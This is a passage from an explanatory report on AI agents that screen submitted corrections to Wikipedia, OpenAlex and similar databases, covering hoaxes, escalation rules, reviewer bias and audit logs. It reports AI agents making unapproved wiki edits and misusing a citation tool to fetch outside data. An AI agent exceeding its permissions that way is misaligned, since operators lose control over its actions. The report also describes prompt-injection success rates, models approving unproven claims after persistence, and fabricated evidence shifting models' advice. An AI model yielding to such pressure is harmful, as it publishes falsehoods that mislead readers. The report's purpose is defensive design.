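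Resident Mario thought that such falsehoods didn't overwhelm Wikipedia because most vandals wouldn't take the trouble to invent a convincing reference. Language models have since made inventing one almost effortless, so Wikipedia can no longer rely on the work involved to deter vandals.

### When the community fails

A few people can also defeat Wikipedia's safeguards by gaining other editors' trust or taking control of the rules. On the Chinese Wikipedia, a user named Zhemao wrote 206 fake entries about medieval Russian history between 2019 and 2022. She claimed academic expertise, used additional accounts to support herself and cited Russian works that few of her readers could check. Because editors remembered her long record, her new articles seemed more credible. A Chinese novelist, Yifan, exposed the hoax after becoming interested in one of her stories and finding that Russian speakers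 could not locate the material she had cited.

For about a decade, a group of nationalist administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia slanted articles on history and politics, including those about crimes committed by Croatia's fascist Ustaša regime during the Second World War. They also blocked editors who objected. Croatian newspapers exposed the bias in 2013, and the education minister warned students not to rely on the site. But the people who could act on these reports locally were the administrators responsible, and the group kept much of its power until 2020, when editors from other Wikimedia projects helped to ban a leading administrator. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's account of the takeover in 2021.

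Paid editors have used networks of false accounts to make one person's interests look like agreement among several people. Wikipedia requires editors to disclose payment, but the people behind the accounts in a case known as Orangemoody did not. They charged businesses to publish articles and protect them from deletion. Editors uncovered the network by comparing the accounts' behavior and technical records, and could not have found it by reading any one article. In 2015, editors of the English Wikipedia blocked 381 of the accounts and deleted 210 articles.

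Sometimes the evidence comes from outside Wikipedia. In his published messages, Jeffrey Epstein complained about the price of changes to his Wikipedia article, including what he described as a monthly fee of "10k". The Signpost (2026) notes that editors later undid such changes. Editors could judge the text without knowing who had paid for it, but the messages revealed the motive.

### AI-written text and AI agents

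Since about 2023, Wikipedia's volunteers have also had to deal with text from language models. That year, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, editors who had noticed unnatural writing started a group to find and remove it. Critical Playground's *Wikipedia vs. the Machines* cites a 2024 Princeton study that found significant AI-written text in over 5 percent of new English pages.

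In August 2025, the English Wikipedia began to allow speedy deletion of articles with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, which means an administrator can remove them without the usual week-long discussion. One reviewer who supported the rule said that volunteers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Another said that false references took experienced editors an enormous amount of time to clean up.

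Faster deletion helps only if editors correctly identify which articles to delete. A high score from an AI-text detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese report on the volunteers' work. People sometimes write like a model, and detectors can miss reworded AI text. The volunteers therefore check whether sources support what the article says. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real but irrelevant German and French sources, and the French one was about a different organism.

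The English Wikipedia went further in March 2026 and prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use the models to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from other editions. They approved the change 40 to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. The vote came around the time of a dispute over an AI agent called Tom, but Beutler Ink says Tom was not the reason for it. Some observers doubted that Wikipedia could enforce the rule, since editors often can't tell who or what wrote a passage.

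In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invented fewer facts but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He was objecting to AI editing articles directly. Wikipedia has long allowed bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves them.

Agents don't always follow that rule. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). But Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that some edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. A gatekeeper that expects only human submitters should also prepare for agents, since they can send many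 more requests.

The sources Wikipedia cites are also getting worse. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Wikipedia had identified more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites with largely AI-generated content. These sites were about a tenth of the roughly 20,000 that the French publication Next had found. Many of the statements that cite these sites may be true, but someone has to check them.

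Fewer people may now be looking for false material. Wikipedia's monthly visits have fallen by over 1.1 billion since 2022, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb quoted by The Signpost in January 2026. Gildersleve points out that Wikipedia depends on its visitors for new editors and donations. People who read its text through a chatbot can't easily see an article's history or fix a mistake.

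### What an unattended agent would lack

A patroller, people who follow the page and eventually a reader who knows the subject may each check a change to Wikipedia, while an unattended agent decides without any of them. Readers may matter most for catching a well-made hoax. A novelist exposed Zhemao's hoaxes, and a 15-year-old publicly questioned the photograph of the toaster's supposed inventor.

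If two reviewers each miss 17 percent of false changes, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 3 percent (0.17 × 0.17). The benefit is smaller on Wikipedia, since a hoax that fools the first reviewer is usually harder to spot. A second copy of the same model would probably help even less, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. An operator could make the checks more independent by using different models with different evidence, but those models would still lack the specialist knowledge of people who happen to care about a subject.

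Wikipedia's editors can also look up what a contributor has done before. A gatekeeper that starts afresh with each submission is safer from hidden instructions, but it won't notice that the same person has submitted 20 suspicious changes. Ordinary software can record each contributor's submissions and look for patterns without showing the model the old text. The operator should use the record to find related submissions, not as proof that a new one is true, given how much trust Zhemao gained.

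An agent also lacks the check of public dispute. In November 2025, Wales objected to Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide and proposed a different opening. Other editors demanded evidence, and one replied that Wales was "just an editor", according to *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026). He had helped to found the site but had no special power over its text. His critics could read his proposal, answer it and point to the sources they had already discussed. Someone arguing with a gatekeeper agent may have no way to find other people who know the evidence. Public dispute is not enough by itself, though, because administrators can block their opponents, as the Croatian administrators did.

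### Where an agent could do better

Volunteers often skip the dull work of opening references, but an agent could do it for every submission. In the beetle article, a model that read French could have detected that the source described another organism. If a source is behind a paywall, as in the Chen Fang hoax, the agent can leave the change unpublished until someone has read the source, so that a promised check isn't forgotten.

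Finding a better reference is harder. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that Wikipedia users who tested SIDE, an AI system that suggests references, were twice as likely to prefer neither of the references shown as to choose SIDE's suggestion. 林 reports that a volunteer's tool for checking whether sources support AI-written text also makes mistakes. Such tools could still save editors time by showing which references to open first.

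An agent could also help with pages that nobody watches. Editors usually protect articles after trouble has begun or when they expect it, and many people already watch those articles. One commenter on Resident Mario's essay argued that hoaxes survive best in "a quiet backwater" for this reason. An agent can work through millions of neglected pages without getting bored. It can compare each statement with its reference and, like the research system CLAIRE, look for contradictions between articles. The obscure subjects on these pages often have few independent sources, so the agent will sometimes be unable to determine what is true. It may still be able to tell that a footnote doesn't support a sentence, because that check requires only the sentence and the source.

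## Which submissions should go to a person?

An agent can open far more references than volunteers can, but it will sometimes publish false changes. The operator may have only a few people to check its work, and an agent would be of little use if they had to read every submission. The operator therefore needs a rule for which submissions the agent should escalate.

### How many false changes get through

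Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive and half are wrong, roughly the share OpenAlex found among its own submissions. Suppose also that the agent accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, rates invented for illustration.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Published | 475 | 50 | 525 |
| Refused | 25 | 450 | 475 |

The agent makes the right decision 92.5 percent of the time, yet 50 of the 525 published changes, or 9.5 percent, are false. To reduce that share to 1 percent without refusing more true corrections, the agent could accept no more than about 1 percent of the false submissions.

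### Repeated attempts

A submitter whose false change is rejected can send it again. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Real attempts are not independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula may not hold if attackers adapt or if some requests are harder than others. A 10 percent success rate could mean that every false change has a one in ten chance of fooling the agent each time it is submitted, or that a tenth of false changes always fool the agent and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating the same request does not change the result.

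Attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

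On the other hand, a submitter can learn from each refusal, and a model may treat a reply more generously than a new request. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide on refunds, insurance claims and similar requests using written criteria and a sheet of verified facts. Each request lacked one required item, such as a receipt, so the correct decision was to deny it. The customer then claimed, without proof, to have the missing item.

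In all seven combinations of model and reasoning setting compared, the models approved this claim 14 to 49 percentage points more often in a reply to a denial than in a new request. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on approved 22.4 percent of the replies but only 3 percent of the new requests. Polite persistence and emotional appeals almost never worked. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of the requests, but it had also helped to select the test cases.

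A line telling the model that the records had been rechecked and hadn't changed removed most of this effect. An operator can also have the agent judge each attempt in a new conversation, so it never sees its earlier refusals.

Resubmissions would still be risky if the agent treated them like new requests. In the example above, 450 of the 475 refused submissions were false. If everyone resubmitted and the agent accepted true and false corrections at the same rates as before, it would publish about 24 more true corrections and 45 more false ones, so about two-thirds of the second-round changes would be false.

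This suggests some limits on resubmission:

- The agent should reconsider a refused change only if the submitter provides a source it hasn't already examined.
- The number of attempts should depend on the agent's error rate. At 10 percent per attempt, two independent attempts give a false change a 19 percent chance and three give it 27 percent.
- The operator should count attempts by record and proposed value, because one person can open many accounts.
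- Once a change reaches the limit, further requests with new evidence should go to a person. Otherwise someone could block a true correction by submitting it badly a few times.

A separate limit on each person's total submissions would reduce the workload. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv recently decided to impose one.

### When a review is worth its cost

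Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change is false. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection and *C* the cost of a review. If a reviewer always decides correctly, the rule is:

- Publish the change if *pA* is less than *C*.
- Refuse it if (1 − *p*)*R* is less than *C*.
- Otherwise, escalate it.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *R* is 5 and *C* is 2. The agent should publish when *p* is below 2/100, or 0.02, and refuse when *p* is above 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. At *p* = 0.1, the expected loss is 10 for publishing and 4.5 for refusing, so a review with a loss of 2 is worthwhile.

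The costs depend on the kind of change. The figures below are also invented.

| Proposed change | *A* | *R* | *C* | Publish below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New opening hours for a café | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New publication year for a book | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Adding an accusation against a living person | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| Removing an unsourced accusation | 5 | 100 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

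The last row covers cases like Charlie Savage's, where refusing a true correction leaves a damaging falsehood in place. In such cases, the agent should remove the statement even if it has considerable doubt about the request.

If the agent gives only a yes or a no, the operator can't use this rule very well. In the first example, 9.5 percent of the changes the agent accepts are false, so with *A* at 100 all 525 would need a review. To separate the safer changes from the riskier ones, the agent has to estimate how likely each one is to be false. The operator also has to check those estimates against later outcomes. About 2 in 100 of the changes rated at 0.02 should turn out to be false.

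Computer scientists study when a model should hand a decision to a person as "learning to defer." *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats this as weighing the downsides of each option and points out that the expert may have information the model lacks. A gatekeeper should therefore consider whether a person could find out more than it can. A librarian with access to a paywalled article can settle a question that the agent can't, but a generalist may know no more than the agent about a medieval Russian battle.

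### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

The rule's main weakness is that an attacker who fools the agent also lowers its estimate of *p*, so the more convincing a false change is, the less likely a person is to review it. Suppose the agent would normally put the chance that a change is false at 0.3, which is high enough to require a review. A convincing fabricated source might reduce that estimate to 0.01, and the agent would publish the change without asking anyone.

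In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, fabricated evidence changed the models' advice as well as their belief in false claims. In 29 percent of cases, the models replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier recommendations.

Some triggers for escalation should therefore be facts that ordinary software can check, whatever the agent believes.

| Trigger | Reason for a review |
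|---|---|
| A claim about a living person | A false claim can damage someone's reputation or livelihood before anyone corrects it |
| A high-traffic record | Many people may read or copy the error within hours |
| A single source | One planted page may be the only support for the change |
| A new account | The operator has no earlier submissions to compare |
| A burst of similar requests | One person may be using several accounts |

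A trigger for submissions about living people should depend on the claim as well as the person, because a change to the open-access status of someone's paper needs less care than a criminal accusation. Traffic is also an incomplete measure of what is at stake. A map of one Ukrainian town may have few readers, but a large bet can depend on it, so the operator should also have a person review changes to records that settle bets.

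A patient attacker can avoid some triggers by using an old account, choosing a quiet page and spacing out requests. Triggers based on a submission's subject are harder to avoid, because an attacker who wants to plant a false claim about a politician has to submit something about that politician.

Attackers may also try to influence who reviews a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes how an attacker can alter an input so that the software sends it to a less accurate expert or to the attacker's associate. Assigning cases at random among qualified reviewers makes this harder.

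### Contributor history on Stack Overflow

Evidence from Stack Overflow supports looking at a contributor's record. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, a November 2026 study, covers nearly 3.9 million edits that users suggested between 2011 and May 2023. It compares accepted and rejected edits on 35 features, including the size of the change, the popularity of the post and the contributor's earlier edits.

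Contributor history was the strongest signal. On average, people whose edits reviewers accepted had an earlier acceptance rate of 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for those whose edits they rejected. (The researchers counted newcomers' rate as zero.) Accepted and rejected edits differed negligibly in their effect on readability.

The researchers then trained a simple model on 100,000 edits and tested it on 20,236 later ones. The model estimates how likely reviewers are to reject an edit, and the operator chooses the threshold above which people should look at it first.

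| Threshold | Edits sent for priority review | Rejected edits caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 52.3% | 80.8% |
| 0.6 | 30.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 14.6% | 41.7% |

Reviewers could look at about half of the edits and still find four-fifths of those they would reject. But the remaining fifth would get through if the site published the other half automatically.

The researchers also compared their simple model with three older language models, which they did not train on this task. On 500 edits, half of them rejected, the simple model caught 78 percent of the rejected edits at a threshold of 0.4. GPT-4o caught 31 percent, Llama-3.3-70B caught 30 percent and Qwen2.5-32B caught 24 percent.

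This comparison exaggerates the simple model's advantage. The language models had access to the edits but not to the contributors' history. The simple model also flagged many more edits, including about half of the good ones. Its overall accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent for the language models.

A rejected edit isn't necessarily false. The researchers examined 690 rejected edits by hand and found that more than half made changes too minor to be worthwhile. Only about 2 percent tried to fix an error but introduced wrong or misleading information. The researchers also warn that reviewers may be biased against contributors with low reputations, in which case the model would learn this bias.

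A gatekeeper should therefore treat a submitter's poor or missing record as a reason to send the submission to a person. But given Zhemao's hoaxes, it shouldn't skip other checks just because the record is good.

### CLAIRE and experienced editors

An agent can also help by finding evidence for a person to judge. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, an agent that looks for contradictory statements in Wikipedia. It searches for related passages, explains unfamiliar terms and scores each possible contradiction. Editors then decide whether there is a real problem.

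In one example, a Wikipedia table dated the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492. The first duke was born that year but received the title in 1515. A fact-checker that stopped at the first page giving the same date as the table could have confirmed the error, whereas CLAIRE is designed to keep looking for contrary evidence.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE for half an hour on one article and used their own tools, including search engines and chatbots, on another. They found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and CLAIRE could help less on ordinary pages because the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

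CLAIRE was much less reliable without human review. When the researchers ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, but they confirmed only 23 as contradictions. An agent that acted on every flag would have been wrong almost half the time. Even a real contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, so an editor still has to consult the original sources.

The 23 confirmed cases suggest that at least 3.3 percent of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact on the site. A gatekeeper could run the same kind of search on each submission and show the reviewer any passage that contradicts it.

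### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Escalation helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the agent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in several kinds of AI-assisted work, although the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

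Expertise reduces people's deference to wrong AI suggestions but doesn't prevent it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers.

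Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a task closer to a gatekeeper's. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles. About 70 percent of the facts were correct. One group saw the whole article, another saw three relevant passages and a third saw a language model's explanation.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Average time per correct judgment |
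|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy were too small to rule out chance, but the share of errors people noticed varied widely. The acceptance and accuracy figures together imply that people caught about 40 percent of the wrong answers with the model's explanation, 74 percent with the whole article and 81 percent with the passages. The participants were members of the public, so professional editors might do better.

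Reviewers also miss more errors when disagreeing takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people saw tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions with suggested values. Those who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People with favorable views of AI missed more errors than skeptics did.

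Participants caught 82 percent of spelling mistakes and invented values, but only 31 percent of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to notice. Similarly, a reviewer may notice a mistyped year but miss a source that doesn't meet the database's standards.

Showing people arguments for and against a model's answer may help them judge it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and math problems. Participants judged 53.8 percent of the answers correctly with no explanation and 60.4 percent with arguments on both sides. But only 25 people saw each type of explanation, and those who saw the model's full reasoning did just as well overall, mostly because they accepted more of the correct answers. In an earlier experiment with 80 people, *Large Language Models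 Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance on the model but were not significantly better than a search engine.

Access to the evidence seems more important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could easily open the evidence documents. Participants did not rely more on wrong answers when given explanations, and they often used the documents to spot misleading explanations.

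A reviewer should see the current record, the proposed change and the relevant passages before seeing the agent's verdict. These should include passages the agent found independently, because a fabricated source can fool a person too. Rejecting the agent's recommendation should take no more clicks or typing than accepting it.

The escalation rule should also account for reviewers' mistakes, because escalating a very doubtful change to a careless reviewer can be worse than refusing it. If reviewers pass a share *m* of false changes, the expected cost of escalation rises from *C* to *C* + *pmA*. Wikipedia's patrollers passed hoaxes at a rate of about 0.17. With *m* at 0.17 and the original costs of 100, 5 and 2, the agent should refuse a change when *p* is above about 0.14, rather than 0.6.

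### When the queue fills up

Suppose a database receives 1,000 submissions a week and escalates 400 to a person. Reviewing those 400 at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. If submissions double and the staff stays the same, the backlog grows by another 400 cases every week.

Academic publishing already has this problem. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a leading AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organizers tripled the reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Not every organization can add reviewers like this. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes how a journal rejected his team's paper without review because submissions had outgrown its capacity.

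Someone can also overload reviewers on purpose, to hide a false change among harmless ones or to delay a true correction. In a simulation, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that reviewers stayed alert longer during such a flood if the system escalated fewer routine cases.

Under the cost rule, the agent publishes riskier changes when reviewers are busy, because each extra case delays another and so raises the true cost of a review, *C*. With *A* at 100 and *R* at 5, the two thresholds move toward each other as *C* rises, and they meet at about *p* = 0.048 when *C* reaches 4.8. The agent would then publish changes more than twice as likely to be false as the original limit of 0.02 allowed. An attacker could cause this by filling the queue. To prevent this, the operator should keep the publishing threshold fixed and let the extra cases wait.

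Software can combine a burst of similar requests into one case, so 200 requests to change the same date need only one decision. It can also reserve some reviewer time for each part of the database, which stops a dispute over one politician from delaying every other correction.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agent. If the workload goes over the limit, the operator should slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The paper also recommends putting known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This can help show whether a reviewer who approves 99 percent of cases has a very good agent or has stopped reading.

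### When the alternative is no review

Unattended decisions are easiest to defend when nobody would otherwise look at the submissions. The table below applies the earlier costs to the 1,000 submissions at the start of this section, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that each false rejection costs 5.

| Policy | Total cost if a false acceptance costs 100 | Total cost if a false acceptance costs 10 |
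|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Refuse everything | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Let the agent decide alone | 5,125 | 625 |
| Have a person check what the agent accepts | 1,175 | 1,175 |

When a false acceptance carries a loss of 10, as with the café's opening hours, letting the agent decide alone gives the lowest total loss, even if reviewers are available. When the loss is 100, refusing every submission is better than letting this agent decide alone. The agent does better than a frozen database only if the loss from a false acceptance is less than 9.5 times the loss from a false rejection.

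Freezing a database has drawbacks too, as the halt at Grokipedia showed. In some research fields, checking data by hand takes so much work that little of it gets done. In *The AI Committee*, Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2026) used a group of agents to check and repair three datasets collected from the web. At best, 97.3 percent of the values the group provided were correct and the data was 73.3 percent complete. But the group was correcting the ordinary mistakes of data-collecting agents, and deliberately planted false evidence would be a harder test.

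Operators also have a middle option between immediate publication and full review. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* proposes that a site could automatically accept low-risk edits if no reviewer steps in during a waiting period. A database with very few staff could do this for minor, reversible changes and hold anything that sets off a trigger until a person is available.

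## How can wrong decisions be found, appealed and undone?

An agent can approve a false change in minutes, but undoing it may take months. Someone has to notice the error and restore the old value, and everyone who copied the record in the meantime has to replace their copy.

### How a false change spreads

Suppose a researcher uses OpenAlex's self-serve process to claim someone else's well-cited paper for their own profile. According to OpenAlex's *Author Curation*, OpenAlex first saves the request as a row in a table. That night, software copies the row into the data warehouse, and the next daily run puts the researcher's identifier on the paper and queues the paper for the search index. Other people's systems then collect the changed record.

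| Who has the false claim | When it arrives | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex's website and search | Within about two days | Someone submits the opposite correction |
| A subscriber to the daily dataset | At the next download | The subscriber loads the new version of the record and discards the old one |
| A user of the free dataset | At the next quarterly release | The user downloads a later release |
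| A university repository or another index | When it next fetches the record | It fetches the record again |
| A language model | When a developer trains it on one of these copies | The developer trains a new model on corrected data |

Meyer (2026), in *Enterprise*, warns subscribers that when a record changes, the old copy stays in the daily dataset beside the new one. A subscriber who merges the files carelessly could keep both the false claim and its correction. OpenAlex refreshes the free dataset only once a quarter, so an error that lasts two days has about a 2 percent chance (2/91) of being copied into it. If it is copied, users of that release have it for about three months.

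Correcting the original record does not correct copies already in use. On August 10, 2018, a vandal gave New York City an antisemitic name on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. Other editors quickly reverted the change, but Mapbox, which supplies maps to Snapchat and other apps, had already collected it for review. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that Mapbox's system flagged the edit on August 16, a human reviewer approved it by mistake, and it appeared on the public map on August 30. Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox's own account, reports that the company fixed the map within an hour of a customer's report. The name had been live for four hours, and some users' devices may have stored it longer.

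Operators often have to rely on users to undo bad changes in their own copies of the data. In October 2025, Unpaywall, a service that finds free copies of papers and shares OpenAlex's code, released a faulty file covering 48 million works and deleted it three hours later. In *Three recent changefiles are super large; here's why*, Priem (2025) asked anyone who had already loaded the file to reverse the changes themselves.

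Errors are hardest to correct once a language model has been trained on them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether mistakes that the European Union had formally corrected in its laws remained in a public dataset used to train legal models. For example, the French version of one directive originally told employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. Of 2,082 such mistakes, 1,989 (95.5 percent) were still in the dataset, which contained the laws as first published and apparently none of the correction notices.

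Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious mistakes of this kind, without giving them any documents. The models committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 45 percent of those gave the erroneous version. When the models saw both versions side by side, they chose the right one 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing. When each version also had a date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time. The labels made this test easy, and Gracia could not show that the models' mistakes came from the datasets he had examined. Still, an operator should publish dated notices of its corrections, because if a record changes without notice, the owner of an old copy has no sign that anything is wrong.

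### Corrections that the system applies again

OpenAlex's software repeatedly works out who wrote each paper, so it could easily undo a correction applied only once. OpenAlex's *Curations* explains that the system therefore reapplies each accepted author correction at every daily run. In a cleanup of institutional affiliations, OpenAlex had removed some wrong matches, but months later the software attached the same text to a different wrong institution.

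A false correction lasts as long as a true one. In the earlier example, even if better software matched the paper to its real author every night, the false claim would override the match each time. OpenAlex could find such errors by having someone recheck any correction that its software keeps contradicting.

OpenAlex stores the submitter's identity with each correction but doesn't show it on the public interface. Hiding it protects submitters from harassment or retaliation, which matters when a correction embarrasses someone powerful. But outsiders can't tell which changes came from the same account, so they can't look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which is how Wikipedia's editors uncovered the Orangemoody network. A permanent pseudonym for each submitter would let outsiders look for these patterns without seeing names, although some submitters could still be identified from the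 records they change.

These details apply to self-serve author corrections, which only profile owners and approved curators can make. OpenAlex may have a different way of storing the changes its ticket agents approve.

### What the log should contain

To reverse a decision, the operator has to know what the record said before and why the agent changed it. The last column shows how much of this information appears in OpenAlex's sample record of an author correction. Some of the gaps are understandable, because no agent weighs evidence in OpenAlex's correction process.

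| What to log | Why it is needed | In OpenAlex's sample record |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new values | To restore the record | Only the value to add or remove |
| The evidence as the agent read it | To judge the decision after a page has changed or disappeared | No |
| The agent's version and reasons | To recheck everything that a faulty version approved | No |
| The submitter | To find the same person's other changes | Yes |
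| The times of submission and publication | To work out which exports contain the change | Yes |
| Any later reversal | To show that the decision was wrong, and who overturned it | No |

The operator should never rewrite a log entry. If it reverses a decision, it should add a new entry. Otherwise nobody can count the agent's mistakes or tell what readers saw on a given day. When Grokipedia relabeled approved suggestions as rejected, only an outsider's copy revealed the change.

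Outsiders can detect rewriting without seeing the whole log if the operator regularly publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the log's contents. Changing even one old entry would produce a different code. Gracia recorded hashes of his research plans in Bitcoin's public ledger, but the ledger proves only that a file existed by a certain time. For three parts of his study, that time was 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the ledger couldn't prove that he had written those plans beforehand. An operator could likewise alter the newest entries unnoticed in the short period before it publishes each hash.

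### Delay and notice

A delay before publication gives people a chance to stop a false change before anyone copies it. OpenAlex's author corrections wait for the next data refresh, and the submitter can cancel them until then. But a delay does little good if nobody checks the record again. Mapbox published the New York edit 20 days after it first appeared, long after OpenStreetMap had removed it. Comparing the edit with the current OpenStreetMap data just before publication would have caught the error.

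The person or business concerned is often the best one to check an edit. A café owner, for example, knows at once whether a new phone number is right. In April 2026, Google began emailing verified and active owners so that they could review important edits to their business profiles before the edits went live. But these emails don't protect unclaimed profiles, which are the ones the fake locksmiths took over. Samantaray doesn't say what happens if an owner ignores the email.

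An operator that sends such notices should use the contact details already on the record, since a scammer could supply false ones with the submission. It should treat the reply as evidence rather than a veto, because a restaurant may want to hide a true report that it has closed, and a politician may want to hide a conviction.

### Reversing everything that relied on one source

When a source turns out to be false, the operator has to find every change that relied on it. Without a systematic search, this can take years, as it has with Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of errors or misconduct. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 of these citations on the English Wikipedia and found that 71.6 percent needed repair, because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards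 without a warning in the text. The citations needing repair lasted a median of 3.68 years.

Editors tended to repair a citation sooner if a program called RetractionBot had flagged it, and later if other researchers had often cited the same paper. These patterns don't prove a cause, but Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a paper that seems authoritative.

With a good log, the operator can list every change that used the discredited source. The operator can then keep the changes that other independent evidence supports and restore the old values for the rest. If someone has edited the same field since, a person should decide, because restoring the old value could delete a valid later correction.

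Reversing changes in bulk can also do damage if their source was sound. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex was marking papers as retracted whenever their records contained a notice of an update, even a minor correction. The false labels then spread to university repositories. If a gatekeeper had automatically reversed every change that relied on a "retracted" paper, it would have thrown out good data. Operators should therefore test a bulk reversal on a small sample first and log it so that they can undo it.

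### Checking a random sample

Many errors will never prompt a complaint, so the operator also has to look for them. The operator can have a person check a random sample of accepted changes, using evidence the person finds independently of the submitter and the agent.

An operator that checks a sample of 300 accepted changes and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all accepted changes are wrong. If a share *p* of all accepted changes is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300. If the operator finds one error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

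| To show that the error rate is below | Changes to check, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes the checker notices every error. If the checker misses one in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent.

A model could check more changes than a person could. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (2026) examined 10,000 randomly chosen records and developed a language model prompt that agreed with human judgments 96 percent of the time. That level of agreement is good enough for a fault that affects one record in eight. But if only 1 percent of changes are false and the model wrongly flags 4 percent of the true ones, then in a sample of 300 changes it will raise about 12 false alarms and catch at most 3 real errors. A person would have to check everything the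 model flagged.

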